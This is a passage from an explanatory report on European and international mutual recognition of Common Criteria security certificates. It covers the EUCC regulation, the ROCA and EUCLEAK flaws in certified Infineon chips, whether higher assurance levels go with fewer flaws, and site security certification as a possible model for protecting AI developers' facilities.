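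Still, there was also demand outside Europe. The Secure Technology Alliance's *What Makes a Smart Card Secure?* (2008) describes smart cards for all American military personnel and federal employees, as well as electronic passports. Yet the United States did not set up mutual recognition of high-assurance smart card certificates with the other members of the worldwide arrangement. Demand for certificates also does not guarantee that they meet users' needs. Eurosmart calculated that the software in a ten-year passport may be in use for 14 years after its certification, and SOG-IS did not require anyone to check during that time whether the software was still secure.

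Shared demand seems to best explain why these products received such attention, and the class was narrow enough to make agreement on attacks and equipment possible. Political closeness mainly explains which states took part. With only one such agreement to study, it is impossible to say whether it would have worked if one of these conditions had been missing.

### A lighter process for two states

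France and Germany have also tried recognizing each other's certificates without most of this apparatus. On 23 March 2022 their cybersecurity agencies signed ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022), which covers the French CSPN and the German BSZ. Both are fixed-time certifications, in which the laboratory has a set number of days to examine the product and try to break it.

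The default workload is 25 person-days, plus ten if the product's essential security functions use cryptography. Unless a special methodology applies, the basic workload must stay between 15 and 50 days. A product too large for this must be evaluated in parts or by another process. The company provides the product, a security target and the user guides, but source code only where the cryptographic analysis needs it. The evaluators assume an attacker of enhanced-basic potential, as at EAL4. If the Swedish company put its firewall through the French process, Germany would recognize a test against a stronger attacker than the one assumed at EAL2, though the evaluators would see far less of the design than at EAL4.

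The company may not change the product during the evaluation, even to correct a bug. The laboratory then presents its findings to the certification body, which must challenge them, and the company can give its opinion only afterwards. These rules make it harder to negotiate a pass.

Either state may refuse a certificate if there is evidence that the process did not meet the requirements, or if either has a special national methodology for that type of product. Each must publish a list of these methodologies, so companies can check in advance where recognition may fail. The agreement is not binding, and a state can leave with four weeks' notice. The two agencies set a two-year term and intended to make the agreement permanent if the cooperation proved "fruitful". They also planned to consider peer reviews and further European members at that point.

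The two agencies began without peer reviews or the detailed attack catalogue that supports the smart card domain. Instead, they planned two technical meetings a year to discuss difficult evaluations and develop common methods. They had long experience of each other, since both countries had belonged to SOG-IS from the beginning and had qualified for smart cards. They even recognized certificates from the previous three years that did not fully meet the new requirements. For a short test of moderate depth, their familiarity with each other apparently replaced much of what attack catalogues and equipment lists provide for chip evaluations.

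## How the European Union turned the agreement into law

The EU's own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Unlike SOG-IS and the agreement between France and Germany, the regulation is binding. It is law in all 27 member states, including Cyprus and others that never signed SOG-IS.

The legal basis is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which common European certification schemes replace national ones with the same scope. The EUCC was the first such scheme. ENISA drafted it in 2020, relying heavily on SOG-IS experience. Much of what SOG-IS experts had agreed, including the points tables for attacks on chips, is now in documents annexed to the EUCC regulation. Laboratories must apply these documents unless their national authority approves an exception.

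The Swedish firewall company would notice the difference mainly in countries like Cyprus, where a Swedish EAL4 certificate used to count only as EAL2. An EUCC certificate of any level has the same legal effect there as in Sweden. The regulation also lacks the older agreements' clauses that let members decline a certificate, although member states remain responsible for their own national security. The company needs a certificate only if a customer or another law requires one.

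### Two levels based on the attacker

The EUCC keeps the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) but sorts certificates into two legal levels, "substantial" and "high". The legal level depends on the strength of the vulnerability test, which is graded from 1 to 5 under the Common Criteria code AVA_VAN.

| EUCC level | AVA_VAN | Attacker in the test | Packages that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | Basic | EAL1 |
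| Substantial | 2 | Basic | EAL2, EAL3 |
| High | 3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
| High | 4 | Moderate | EAL5 |
| High | 5 | High | EAL6, EAL7 |

The Cybersecurity Act has a third level, "basic", which the EUCC leaves out. The EUCC also forbids companies to assess their own products, a practice that computer makers proposed unsuccessfully in 1993.

A company that applies for a certificate should now describe the product's intended use and the risks involved, and the certification body should judge whether the chosen level fits them. The company may label the product, and the label must show both the AVA_VAN number and the legal level. Such labels would have helped the purchasing officer who could not tell three "EAL4+" products apart, because they would have shown a 3 for FortiOS, a 4 for genuscreen and a 5 for Waterfall's gateway.

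However, such a certificate may now be harder to get for products like the last two. The regulation reserves AVA_VAN 4 and 5 for the two technical domains and for products covered by a listed protection profile. The original list had two profiles, both for equipment used in electronic signature services. Any other product needs the national authority's approval as an exceptional case, including approval of the evaluation method. The Europeans had stopped recognizing such evaluations in 2010, and the regulation now discourages certification bodies from doing them.

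### Private companies as certifiers

At the "substantial" level, the certification body and the laboratory each need accreditation from the national accreditation body. At the "high" level, both also need authorization from the national cybersecurity certification authority, which has to interview their staff and review at least one pilot project.

Under the EUCC, unlike under SOG-IS, the certification body can be a private company at either level, and a country can have several. A newcomer to high-assurance work has to convince its own national authority, whereas under SOG-IS it had to convince every other member. Other states can look at the authority's report during a peer review, but they might not assess the body itself until years after it has started issuing certificates.

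The same company can evaluate a product and certify it. On 30 June 2026 Applus+ Laboratories issued its first EUCC certificate, at the "substantial" level, for wireless network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer H3C. Applus+ had also evaluated the equipment. Combitech (2026), a Swedish company with both a laboratory and a certification body, requires the two to remain strictly independent, as the regulation does. But both have the same owner, who earns more if manufacturers come back. The members of the worldwide arrangement insisted on a government behind every certification body partly to avoid this situation.

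The regulation relies on later checks to compensate. Each year, national authorities must examine a sample of at least 4% of EUCC certificates, selected by risk. If a certification body or laboratory has broken the rules, the authority must identify the affected certificates and may have another laboratory repeat some of the work. The worldwide arrangement has nothing like these powers, but authorities can use them only after a certificate has been issued, and peer assessment is not compulsory at the "substantial" level.

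### When someone finds a flaw

A certificate under the older agreements mostly described a product on the day the evaluation ended. Under the EUCC, the company has duties for as long as the certificate is valid, normally up to five years. A longer validity period needs the national authority's consent.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the Swedish firewall two years after certification. The company must already have published a way to receive such reports. It records the flaw and works out whether an attacker of the strength assumed in the certificate could exploit it, if necessary by calculating the attack potential. What happens next depends on the answer:

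- If only a stronger attacker could exploit the flaw, it counts as residual. The certificate stands, and the company has to keep an eye on the flaw in case the product's surroundings change.
- If an attacker within the assumed range could exploit it and a fix is possible, the company proposes the fix and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If no fix is possible, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate.

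The maker of a flawed chip also has to warn companies whose certified products are built on it. The national authority shares the information, but not instructions for exploiting the flaw, with its counterparts and ENISA, which can ask whether other certified products have the same problem. This improves considerably on SOG-IS, which did not require such follow-up.

The weak point is that the company makes the first assessment. It has an interest in a high score, because a high score means the attack is difficult and the certificate is unaffected. The regulation also sets no deadline in days for this analysis, only a period "appropriate for the exploitability and criticality" of the flaw. The certification body can ask for the company's information, but only if it knows there may be a problem.

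A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority may extend this to a year in total. The company that holds the certificate must then tell its customers why, apart from details that would create a security risk. A company that ignores its obligations gets no more than 30 days to correct the problem before it faces suspension or withdrawal of the certificate, and repeated violations lead to withdrawal. ENISA must publish whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

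The scheme partly solves the problem of a patched firewall no longer matching its certificate. A company can have its patching procedure certified along with the product, according to *EUCC versus CCRA/SOGIS*, a presentation for Applus+ (Carrió, 2024). If the company then discovers a critical flaw, it may send the patch to the laboratory and to customers at the same time. The Commission amended the scheme in December 2025, partly to deal with products that have stayed the same while attackers have improved. If such a product fails reassessment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope, according to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks European legislation.

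### The end of the national schemes

The regulation entered into force on 27 February 2024 and has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes covering the same products lost their effect on that date, though they could finish evaluations already under way until 27 February 2026. BSI certified genua's firewall genugate 11.0 four days before that deadline. The evaluators had assumed an attacker with high attack potential, so the same certificate would probably have required special approval under the EUCC.

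National certificates remain valid until they expire, according to Javier Tallón, an expert interviewed by Applus+ Laboratories. With a five-year term, the last will run until early 2031, and buyers will come across both national and European certificates until then.

The agencies that ran the old schemes have taken different roles under the EUCC. France's ANSSI became a certification body and issued the first two certificates about six weeks after the scheme started, one of them for a truck tachograph card made by Thales. Germany's BSI also issues EUCC certificates. Sweden chose to have only private certification bodies, so its former certification body now supervises the companies that do this work.

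In late October 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 112 EUCC certificates, some of them for protection profiles. Well over half of the first 50 entries were for chips, smart cards and the software on them, including at least twelve for electronic travel documents. The law covers every kind of IT product, but so far its main users seem to come from the industry that already used European recognition the most. The 112 certificates in twenty months are a modest number compared with the 295 products that schemes worldwide certified in 2018. Some manufacturers evidently used the national schemes for as long as they could, so the total is a poor guide to future demand.

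### Did EU states leave the worldwide arrangement?

In October 2024, Carrió wrote on a slide about the EUCC's timetable that member states would "end their participation in the CCRA". Yet Common Criteria later announced two EU countries as new members, Belgium in December 2024 and Cyprus in August 2025.

Carrió had reason to expect a break because the national schemes were about to close, private companies were about to start certifying, and the worldwide arrangement accepts only certification under a government's authority. The EU had no agreement with the other members to replace the arrangement. Eurosmart (2023) had foreseen this a year earlier and asked member states to keep the arrangement until the EU had an equivalent. The regulation's preamble allowed them to continue existing cooperation with outside states for an unspecified "limited period".

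The arrangement's Management Committee provisionally settled the matter in a procedure dated 19 March 2025, five months after the presentation. Under the procedure, EU states stay in the arrangement and their EUCC certificates can carry its mark. The Common Criteria portal's *Members of the CCRA* still listed Spain and Sweden as issuing members in July 2025. Belgium and Cyprus had even less reason to stay away, since they only accept certificates and had no national scheme under the arrangement to lose.

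According to ENISA, the other members of the arrangement still recognize EUCC certificates from a public certification body that is itself an issuing member, such as BSI. They recognize certificates from a private body only if the national authority gives each one extra supervision. EU states in the arrangement still recognize certificates from members outside the EU, such as Japan.

CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) describes how Sweden carries out this supervision. CSEC, the former certification body within the Defence Materiel Administration, examines the methods and technical competence of the private certifier and its laboratory before licensing them. For each product, it reviews the security target, the work plan, the evaluation technical report and the certification report. It can do this review at the end, or even after the company has its EUCC certificate. Private certifiers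 also have to take part when other countries assess Sweden, and the assessors may review at least one certificate from each certifier.

If CSEC finds a problem, it refuses the worldwide mark, but this does not automatically affect the EUCC certificate. The Swedish firewall could therefore have a certificate with legal effect in 27 countries even though the Swedish government's experts had decided that the evaluation did not meet the requirements of a non-binding arrangement. The experts would presumably tell the colleagues who supervise the EUCC, who could investigate.

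The worldwide mark also covers lower assurance levels than the European certificate. Combitech can certify products at "high", but it tells its customers that other members of the arrangement may recognize its certificates up to EAL2. A firewall certified at "high" would be recognized in full in Cyprus but only up to EAL2 in Japan. ENISA calls the procedure a "short-term solution" and acknowledges that full mutual recognition does not yet exist.

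### Terms for states outside the EU

A state outside the EU that wants full recognition has to conclude an agreement with the EU as a whole. Unlike SOG-IS, the regulation has no geographical limit, but it asks for a good deal:

- a public supervisory authority, independent of the bodies it supervises, with powers to investigate and to impose dissuasive penalties
- an independent accreditation body that uses standards equivalent to the EU's
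- working procedures for reporting and disclosing flaws
- a complaints procedure with effective legal remedies
- cooperation with EU authorities, including information about certificates that may break the rules

For the "high" assurance level, the state also needs an authority that carries out or delegates equivalent evaluation work, and a joint form of peer assessment. Most of these conditions concern legal institutions. A country might have excellent evaluators and still fail to meet them because no authority can fine a manufacturer that conceals a flaw. Carrió pointed out that such penalties were not required outside the EUCC, which helps explain why no agreement has replaced the worldwide arrangement.

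Norway and the UK both belonged to SOG-IS. Norway is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the single market's law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Commission marked the EUCC regulation as relevant to the EEA, and ENISA has included Norway's authority in its schedule of peer reviews. Norway therefore has a route into the scheme without an agreement for outsiders, although each EU act must become part of the EEA agreement before it applies there. Norway also had less to lose, because its certificates had been recognised only up to EAL4.

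The UK was once one of the qualified smart card certifiers, but it gave up its scheme in 2019 and then left the EU, so it now has the same status as any other non-EU state. To regain its former position, it would have to rebuild a national scheme and then negotiate an agreement. As a consuming member of the worldwide arrangement, it still recognizes European certificates that carry the mark, but only within that arrangement's limits.

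### The proposed revision and its critics

In early 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 act. The Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) sent the Swedish government its objections on 18 May 2026. Several points in FMV's *Svar på remiss av Europeiska kommissionens cybersäkerhetspaket* (2026) concern recognition.

Under the proposal, each scheme would have to specify which testing and certification work for the "high" assurance level may take place outside the EEA. FMV doubted the Commission's reasons, one of which is that bodies elsewhere are not subject to the EU's cybersecurity rules for important organizations. Other countries could use the same argument against European laboratories, which would make mutual recognition impossible. FMV wanted any restriction to rest on purely technical grounds.

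The proposal would also ban components from "high-risk suppliers" in certified products that the EU has identified as key assets. ENISA's list already includes products from the Chinese companies ZTE, H3C and Hikvision, so a supplier's origin has not been an obstacle so far. FMV supported the aim but did not want certifiers to decide which suppliers are dangerous. Testing whether a camera resists an attack gives a laboratory no special knowledge of whether the camera's maker might obey a foreign intelligence service.

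Another provision would allow technical specifications that only the parties concerned may see. FMV strongly opposed this, because it is unfair to require a company to meet a rule it may not read. Yet smart card evaluation has long depended on a catalogue of attacks whose details are secret. Experts who know each other can work with such a document fairly easily, but it is more awkward in a law that is supposed to treat every laboratory and manufacturer equally.

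FMV's comments also show that practice could differ between countries under the same law. Because Sweden has only private certifiers, FMV would prefer to check only that they followed the proper procedures, even at "high", and not review their technical conclusions. In France and Germany, government agencies do certification work themselves. If FMV's preference were adopted, Cyprus might have to give the same legal effect to a "high" certificate that government experts had studied closely and one for which officials had checked only the procedures.

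The EU can require every laboratory to own the right equipment, pass a pilot evaluation and use the same points table, but it cannot make evaluators think of attacks that are not in the catalogue. Although SOG-IS had the same limit, its members could examine another country's certification body before agreeing to rely on its high-assurance work. The EUCC requires them to rely on that work before they have examined the body.

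FMV doesn't seem to expect the law to settle questions of trust. It wrote, in arguing against new fees for certification bodies, that Swedish customers may find it important for Swedish companies to do the evaluation and certification, especially when the state buys equipment for its armed forces.

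## What high-assurance certificates missed

The German chipmaker Infineon makes security chips for passports, bank cards and computers, and offers a library of cryptographic code for them. Many of these chips have high-assurance certificates, mostly from Germany's BSI. Outside researchers found a serious flaw in the library in 2017 and another in 2024. Evaluators had examined the code many times by then, mostly in smart cards, the product class for which the European states had agreed on attack methods and laboratory requirements.

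### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

RSA is a widely used method for encrypting and signing data. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which nobody else should be able to work out from the public key. Infineon's library generated RSA keys that were too regular, so an attacker could calculate some private keys from the public ones without physical access to the card.

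Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno, Ca' Foscari University of Venice and the company Enigma Bridge discovered the flaw, now known as ROCA. They reported it to Infineon on 1 February 2017, according to the security company Qualys. Devices certified at EAL5 with additions had contained the flaw since at least 2012, according to *Public disclosure*, a notice by the Masaryk research group CRoCS. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues linked 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16. The faulty code therefore probably passed at least 16 evaluations in about five years.

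Estonia's identity card had a French certificate and ran on an Infineon chip with the faulty library. On 20 June 2017 EU governments received an incident report from an Austrian health-card provider that named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card was not one of the two. Estonian officials learned of the problem only on 30 August, when the researchers contacted the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*. In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves complained that neither Infineon nor the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, had told Estonia.

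Estonians use their electronic ID cards to vote, sign contracts and collect prescriptions. On 31 October the government began offering an update that cardholders could install from home. It switched the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, another family of cryptographic methods. About 40,000 people had installed it two days later, according to AFP's *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017). On 4 November the authorities disabled the digital certificates of more than 760,000 cards, Global Voices reported. A month after the update became available, nearly half of the affected cards had it. The Estonian company Cybernetica explains that older signatures stayed valid because they carried time stamps.

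RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) calls Estonia's 800,000 flawed cards a "negligible share" of the worldwide total. In Spain, police deactivated the digital certificates on identity cards made since April 2015. IT Pro cites a Spanish newspaper's estimate that the move could affect over 17 million cards.

The EUCC's rules for tracing a flaw through dependent products did not yet exist. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) relays recommendations that concern recovery more than evaluation, such as depending less on a single identity platform and being ready to replace cryptographic algorithms.

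Estonia may also have required too little of certification. Arnis Paršovs, who studied the card's history at the University of Tartu, concluded that certification of the card platforms had been "just a formality". This let the parties introduce new cards quickly, but they missed security flaws.

### EUCLEAK and the signature code

The second flaw was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a method of signing data with elliptic curves. How long one step took depended on a secret number. Someone holding the device could measure its electromagnetic signals, recover the private key and clone the device. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described the flaw after two years of intermittent work at NinjaLab, a small French security company.

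Roche estimates that the code went through about 80 evaluations and slightly fewer than 30 reviews of minor changes between 2010 and 2024. Evaluators assumed an attacker with high attack potential for most of the chips, and moderate attack potential for the TPMs, which protect a computer's start-up process. BSI issued all but two of the certificates on Roche's list, and the Dutch scheme issued those two.

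One of the chips, the M7892 B11, had both flaws. BSI certified it five times between 2012 and 2020, the last time at EAL6 with additions. Evaluators therefore examined the chip again after ROCA had raised doubts about Infineon's library, but they still missed the leak in the signature code.

Evaluators are unlikely to have missed the flaw for lack of expensive equipment, since Roche put the cost of a sufficient setup at about €10,000. They could also read the source code, which he could not. But he had much more time than the three or so person-months that ENISA gives for attack tests on a new chip. Researchers had also considered this type of calculation safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack on it. Infineon had included a countermeasure that turned out to be too weak, and evaluators may well have noticed the variation in timing and decided that the countermeasure was enough.

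The number of affected devices is unknown. Roche confirmed the flaw in all YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than version 5.7, which owners cannot update. He suspected that every Infineon security chip with the company's library was vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rated the flaw in the company's own security key at 4.9 on a ten-point severity scale. German passports and identity cards are not affected because, although some contain Infineon chips, none combine them with Infineon's library, as BSI explained in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

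Roche told Infineon and two certification bodies, BSI and France's ANSSI, about EUCLEAK on the same day, more than four months before he published. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software and shared information through a SOG-IS disclosure process.

Electronic cards that German doctors, dentists and other health professionals use to sign documents were also affected. Gematik, the agency responsible for the country's digital health network, withdrew its approval of the affected cards in January 2025. Heise online's *Digital Health* reports that one card provider sued and won in two courts. The court found no acute danger, since an attacker would have needed the card, its PIN, special equipment and expert knowledge. The providers replaced the cards anyway, with a deadline of 30 June 2026. ZKN (2025), a regional dental chamber,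 told its members that this was a precaution. The providers have since blocked the old cards, according to the medical software company medatixx. Neither the providers nor the authorities disclosed how many cards there were.

### How one evaluation reaches many products

If the Swedish company writes passport software for an Infineon chip, its laboratory relies on the chip's German certificate instead of evaluating the chip again, and checks that the software uses the chip as the German report prescribes. Another company may then build on the Swedish product. If the German evaluation missed a flaw, the later laboratories have little reason to look for it, and every state that recognizes the certificates accepts the same mistake.

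The Feitian card on which Roche developed his attack is a real example. In 2018, Norway's scheme certified that card or a similar one at EAL5 with additions, and it contained the M7892 B11 that BSI had certified.

To find out how common such dependence is, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (*Chain of trust*, 2024) searched the public documents of 5,394 certified products for the identification numbers of other certificates. They found 2,712 references. Two of the researchers classified 400 of these by hand, and the team used half of that sample to train a program that tells references to a reused component from references to an earlier version of the same product. The program misclassifies about one reference in ten.

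About 62% of smart cards reused a certified component, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The ten most widely used products, all chips, were components of 23% of the smart cards with valid certificates in November 2023. The most widely used chip across all years contained the library version with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other products referred to its certificate directly or through intermediate products.

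A reference does not prove that a flaw has spread, since the later product may not use the faulty part. The researchers therefore read the documents for 15 groups of linked products, leaving out one group of 707 that was too large to check by hand. In 170 of 245 references (69%), the later product used the whole component. But the documents rarely show which functions it uses, so this figure measures exposure to risk, not the number of vulnerable products.

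Some schemes limit how old a reused evaluation may be. Germany and the Netherlands require reassessment of the oldest certificate in a chain of reused evaluations every 18 months. By the researchers' count, 1% of Dutch smart card certificates relied on an older evaluation, compared with 19% of French, 23% of German and 57% of Spanish ones. The true figures could be lower because some reassessments may not have been published, and the French figure had fallen to 4% for certificates issued since 2020. Even so, a state that accepts all four countries' certificates as equal accepts chip evaluations of rather different ages.

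Reuse can also fail when the component works as documented. In 2019 researchers found a timing leak called Minerva in a smart card with a French certificate. The card used a certified cryptographic toolkit that offered a protected and a fast version of the same functions, and its maker had probably chosen the fast one by mistake. The laboratory that evaluated the card was supposed to check such choices.

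Mutual recognition only partly explains why the errors spread. Infineon would have sold the same chip in many countries without it, and laboratories also reuse evaluations within a single country. Separate evaluations in every state would have given laboratories more chances to find the flaws, but laboratories that learn from the same catalogue of attacks are likely to miss the same things. Repeating an evaluation is most useful when the second laboratory works differently from the first.

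References at least make it possible to trace a flaw. On the official Common Criteria portal, a search for the ROCA library's name returned 3 certificates and a search for its version number returned 32, while Janovsky and colleagues identified 135. But the references did not lead from the two products in the Austrian warning to Estonia's card, which used a different chip. An expert had to know that the chips shared a library to make the connection.

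### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

The 2023 study also tested whether products with higher Evaluation Assurance Levels have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The researchers collected 5,356 certificates and wrote a program to match product names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. It matched 684 certificates, and 89% of the matches in a hand-checked sample were correct. Of all the certificates, 362 had at least one known vulnerability.

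The table gives rank correlations for vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. A value of −1 would mean that products with stricter requirements always had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and a value of 0 would mean that there was no such pattern.

| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Strength of the vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
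| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Developer's control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The assurance level was practically unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities, and the other correlations with that number were very weak. Vulnerabilities in products with higher assurance levels tended to be less severe. The correlation was −0.28, so the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings, although Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong.

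These figures leave out smart cards. The industry seldom reports flaws to the American database, so the researchers found only two vulnerabilities for the whole category, ROCA and one in a chip used in Google's Titan security key. Smart cards make up 72% of the valid certificates at EAL4 or above, so the study provides little evidence about the products that evaluators examine most closely, including the chips with the two Infineon flaws.

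Even for other products, it is hard to isolate the effect of the evaluation:

- A data diode can reach EAL7 partly because it does so little, and it would probably have few flaws without a certificate.
- Researchers search popular products more thoroughly, so a long list of vulnerabilities may reflect attention as much as poor quality.
- The program cannot tell whether a flaw lies in the part of the product that evaluators examined.

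The last problem can be serious. Norway certified a network camera on the assumption that nobody could connect a malicious device to its local network. Evaluators probably never tested the camera's network connection, but a flaw in it would still count against the certificate, both in this study and in the eyes of the camera's owner.

An earlier study by Kaluvuri and colleagues covered only certificates at EAL4 and above, so it could not compare them with lower-level ones. To measure the effect of evaluation properly, researchers would have to compare similar products evaluated at different depths, searching each equally hard for flaws.

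### Who pays the laboratory

Security economists, most prominently the late Ross Anderson of Cambridge, have long objected that developers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. According to Janovsky and colleagues, this gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail.

The usual reply is that the certification body reviews every report and can refuse the certificate. It also licenses the laboratory, and losing that license would hurt the laboratory far more than losing a customer.

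Review by a certifier helps guard against careless or dishonest laboratories, but it helps less with a flaw that nobody has thought of. A certifier can see which attacks the evaluators tried and whether they documented them properly, but won't notice that the report omits an attack the certifier doesn't know either. There is no evidence that a laboratory noticed ROCA or EUCLEAK and kept quiet to please Infineon, and a laboratory paid by the government could also have missed both.

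Because developers pay the laboratories, payment may still have reduced the chance of finding the flaws. The laboratory that evaluates a product usually does the later re-evaluations too, so the roughly 80 evaluations of Infineon's code were probably not 80 independent attempts. A developer has little reason to pay a new laboratory to start from scratch, and a familiar one may concentrate on what has changed since its last evaluation. A certification body could require an occasional change of laboratory, though this would take more time and money.

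The way developers limit what gets evaluated is better evidence of their influence. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 notices about minor changes to products in which a vulnerability had come to light since certification. One developer left a vulnerable feature in the product and updated the instructions to tell users to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product received its certificate. Several argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part and gave their reasons only in an unpublished document. Certification bodies accepted all of these responses, so stricter laboratories alone would not have prevented them.

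### What can be inferred from a missed flaw

Flaws that evaluators find before certification are normally not made public. The developer fixes them or gives up on the certificate, and the laboratory's report stays confidential. Outsiders learn only about the flaws that evaluators missed, so they cannot calculate what share evaluations catch. Certification bodies could publish anonymous totals of the flaws that laboratories find, which would make it much easier to judge whether evaluations are worth their price.

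Roche's report contains some indirect evidence that the work on Infineon's chips had value. He first attacked the main calculation in the signature code without success, then turned to the step with the leak. He also advised people to keep using vulnerable security keys, because they still protect against fake login pages and because copying one requires physical access and considerable skill. ROCA is harder to reconcile with a high-assurance certificate, because it allowed remote attacks on any card with a weak key, whereas an attacker could exploit EUCLEAK against only one device at a time.

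Together, the two cases show that even an EAL6 certificate does not prove that a product has no serious flaw. They do not show that an unevaluated chip would have been just as safe, because nobody has searched comparable unevaluated chips with the same effort. They also show that the damage depends heavily on whether devices already in use can be fixed. Estonia could change the keys on its cards over the internet, so most cardholders could keep their cards, but owners of an older YubiKey have to buy a new one or accept the risk.

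## Certifying the place where a product is made

Infineon's two flaws were mistakes in its own code, but a chip can also become insecure because of what happens before delivery. A thief may copy the secret parts of the design, or an employee may alter them, and a laboratory that tests only the finished chip could easily miss both. From EAL3 upward, evaluators therefore also look at the place where a company develops and makes its product, including the doors, networks and staff.

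These site checks are closer to what states would need for AI developers than any other work they accept from each other under the Common Criteria. Companies protect both chip designs and model weights mainly by controlling who can get near them.

### Which levels include development security

The standard calls this requirement development security. It belongs to a group of requirements that *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a note from June 2005, describes as dealing with the developer's site, while another group deals with the customer's. Part 5 of the Common Criteria makes development security stricter at EAL6:

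| Package | What the company must do | Recognized worldwide since 2014? | Recognized under SOG-IS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, EAL2 | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EAL3, EAL4 | Describe its security measures and apply them | No | Yes |
| EAL5 | The same | No | Only in technical domains |
| EAL6, EAL7 | Also justify why the measures are sufficient | No | Only in technical domains |

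The security measures can be physical, procedural or related to personnel, and they must protect the confidentiality and integrity of the design. Confidentiality matters more for some products than for others. An open-source firewall has no secret code to steal, but its maker still has to prevent an employee from inserting a back door.

The 2014 cut to EAL2 therefore removed development security from general worldwide recognition. Suppose evaluators visit the Swedish firewall company for an EAL4 certificate and discover that any employee can change the source code unnoticed. The company must fix this to pass. A Japanese ministry benefits from the fix, but Japan has not agreed to recognize the check that led to it. Adding development security to an EAL2 evaluation would not help, because members would not recognize the addition, and no collaborative protection profile listed in November 2025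 went above EAL2. Site checks probably lost recognition because they belonged to the levels members stopped recognizing, not because members objected to the checks in particular.

### How a site gets its own certificate

A chip may pass through a dozen sites around the world, many of which work for several companies. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007) gives the example of mask shops, which make the stencils for printing circuits onto chips. If results could not be reused, the same shop might have to show its fences and log files to a new laboratory for every product. To avoid this, Germany's BSI led a project that produced a procedure for a certification body to certify a site without reference to any particular product. Several laboratories tried out the procedure before its publication.

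The company first decides what counts as the site, which can be one floor of a building or several locations in different countries. It then writes a site security target, which resembles a product's security target but contains only assurance requirements, because a building has no security functions as the standard defines them. The company lists the threats to the site. Examples in the procedure include a paid hacker who copies design files over the network, an employee who modifies the source code, and a cleaner who steals confidential documents. The company also states how strong an attacker the site's measures are meant to withstand.

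A laboratory examines this document and the company's security documentation, and normally visits the site. Because there may be no product under evaluation at the time, the evaluators look at procedures more than results. For example, they check whether the site has a reliable way of labeling product versions, rather than whether a particular chip has the right label. To check that people follow the procedures, they can use records from earlier products, interview staff and watch them work. The certification body then issues the certificate, as it does for a product.

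BSI (2024) issued such a certificate for the Berlin site where Bundesdruckerei produces electronic passports and identity cards. The German laboratory SRC did the evaluation, which included the stricter version of development security. The certificate ran from 19 July 2024 to 5 September 2026, a little over two years, whereas a product normally stays in the Common Criteria catalogue for five years.

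As long as a site's certificate is valid and the site has not changed, laboratories can use the certificate for any product made there without another visit. Minor changes require only a short maintenance procedure, but bigger changes require a new certificate. Once a certificate has expired, the site must be re-evaluated. If a company moves its testing from Cologne to Berlin, evaluators have to examine the Berlin site but not the company's other sites again.

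A published site security target may leave out confidential details, such as how the site's security works internally, but it must explain what the site needs from the rest of the supply chain and what it provides in return. An outsider can therefore learn which activities a certificate covers, but probably can't judge the quality of security measures such as the alarm system.

Common Criteria published the procedure as guidance, so members do not have to recognize site certificates issued under it. Even before 2014, the worldwide arrangement covered the certificate of a product made at the site but not the site certificate. A laboratory in another country could use the site certificate if its own certification body agreed.

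### What European evaluators expect to find

The general evaluation methodology tells evaluators to examine development security but sets no minimum. Each evaluator decides which measures are acceptable, so one might approve a fence that another would reject. European states reduced this problem for smart cards by agreeing on a common list. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), the EU version, is based on a SOG-IS document. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) continued that SOG-IS document in parallel. According to ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), a web page that collects the EU versions, a second EU version replaced the first in December 2025. The details below come from the first EU version.

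The list assumes an attacker with high attack potential. Its objectives are compulsory wherever they apply, but a company may replace most of the suggested measures with its own if it shows that they give the same protection. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, is "neither necessary nor sufficient".

A site needs at least two layers of protection, one that detects intruders and one that stops them. The company should show that an intruder would need longer to get through the second layer than the guards would need to arrive. If the guards take ten minutes, a wall that resists a power tool for five is not enough. Evaluators also have to consider air ducts, cable openings and windows that someone could reach from a balcony. People get access only to the areas they need, and the person who sets access rights in the system should not also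 hand out badges. Access to the most sensitive material should require two authorized people together.

If a site holds only electronic data, the stopping layer may be logical, such as a network with strong access controls and no product data on local machines. An AI developer's offices might qualify for this exception, but the data center that stores the weights would still need a physical stopping layer.

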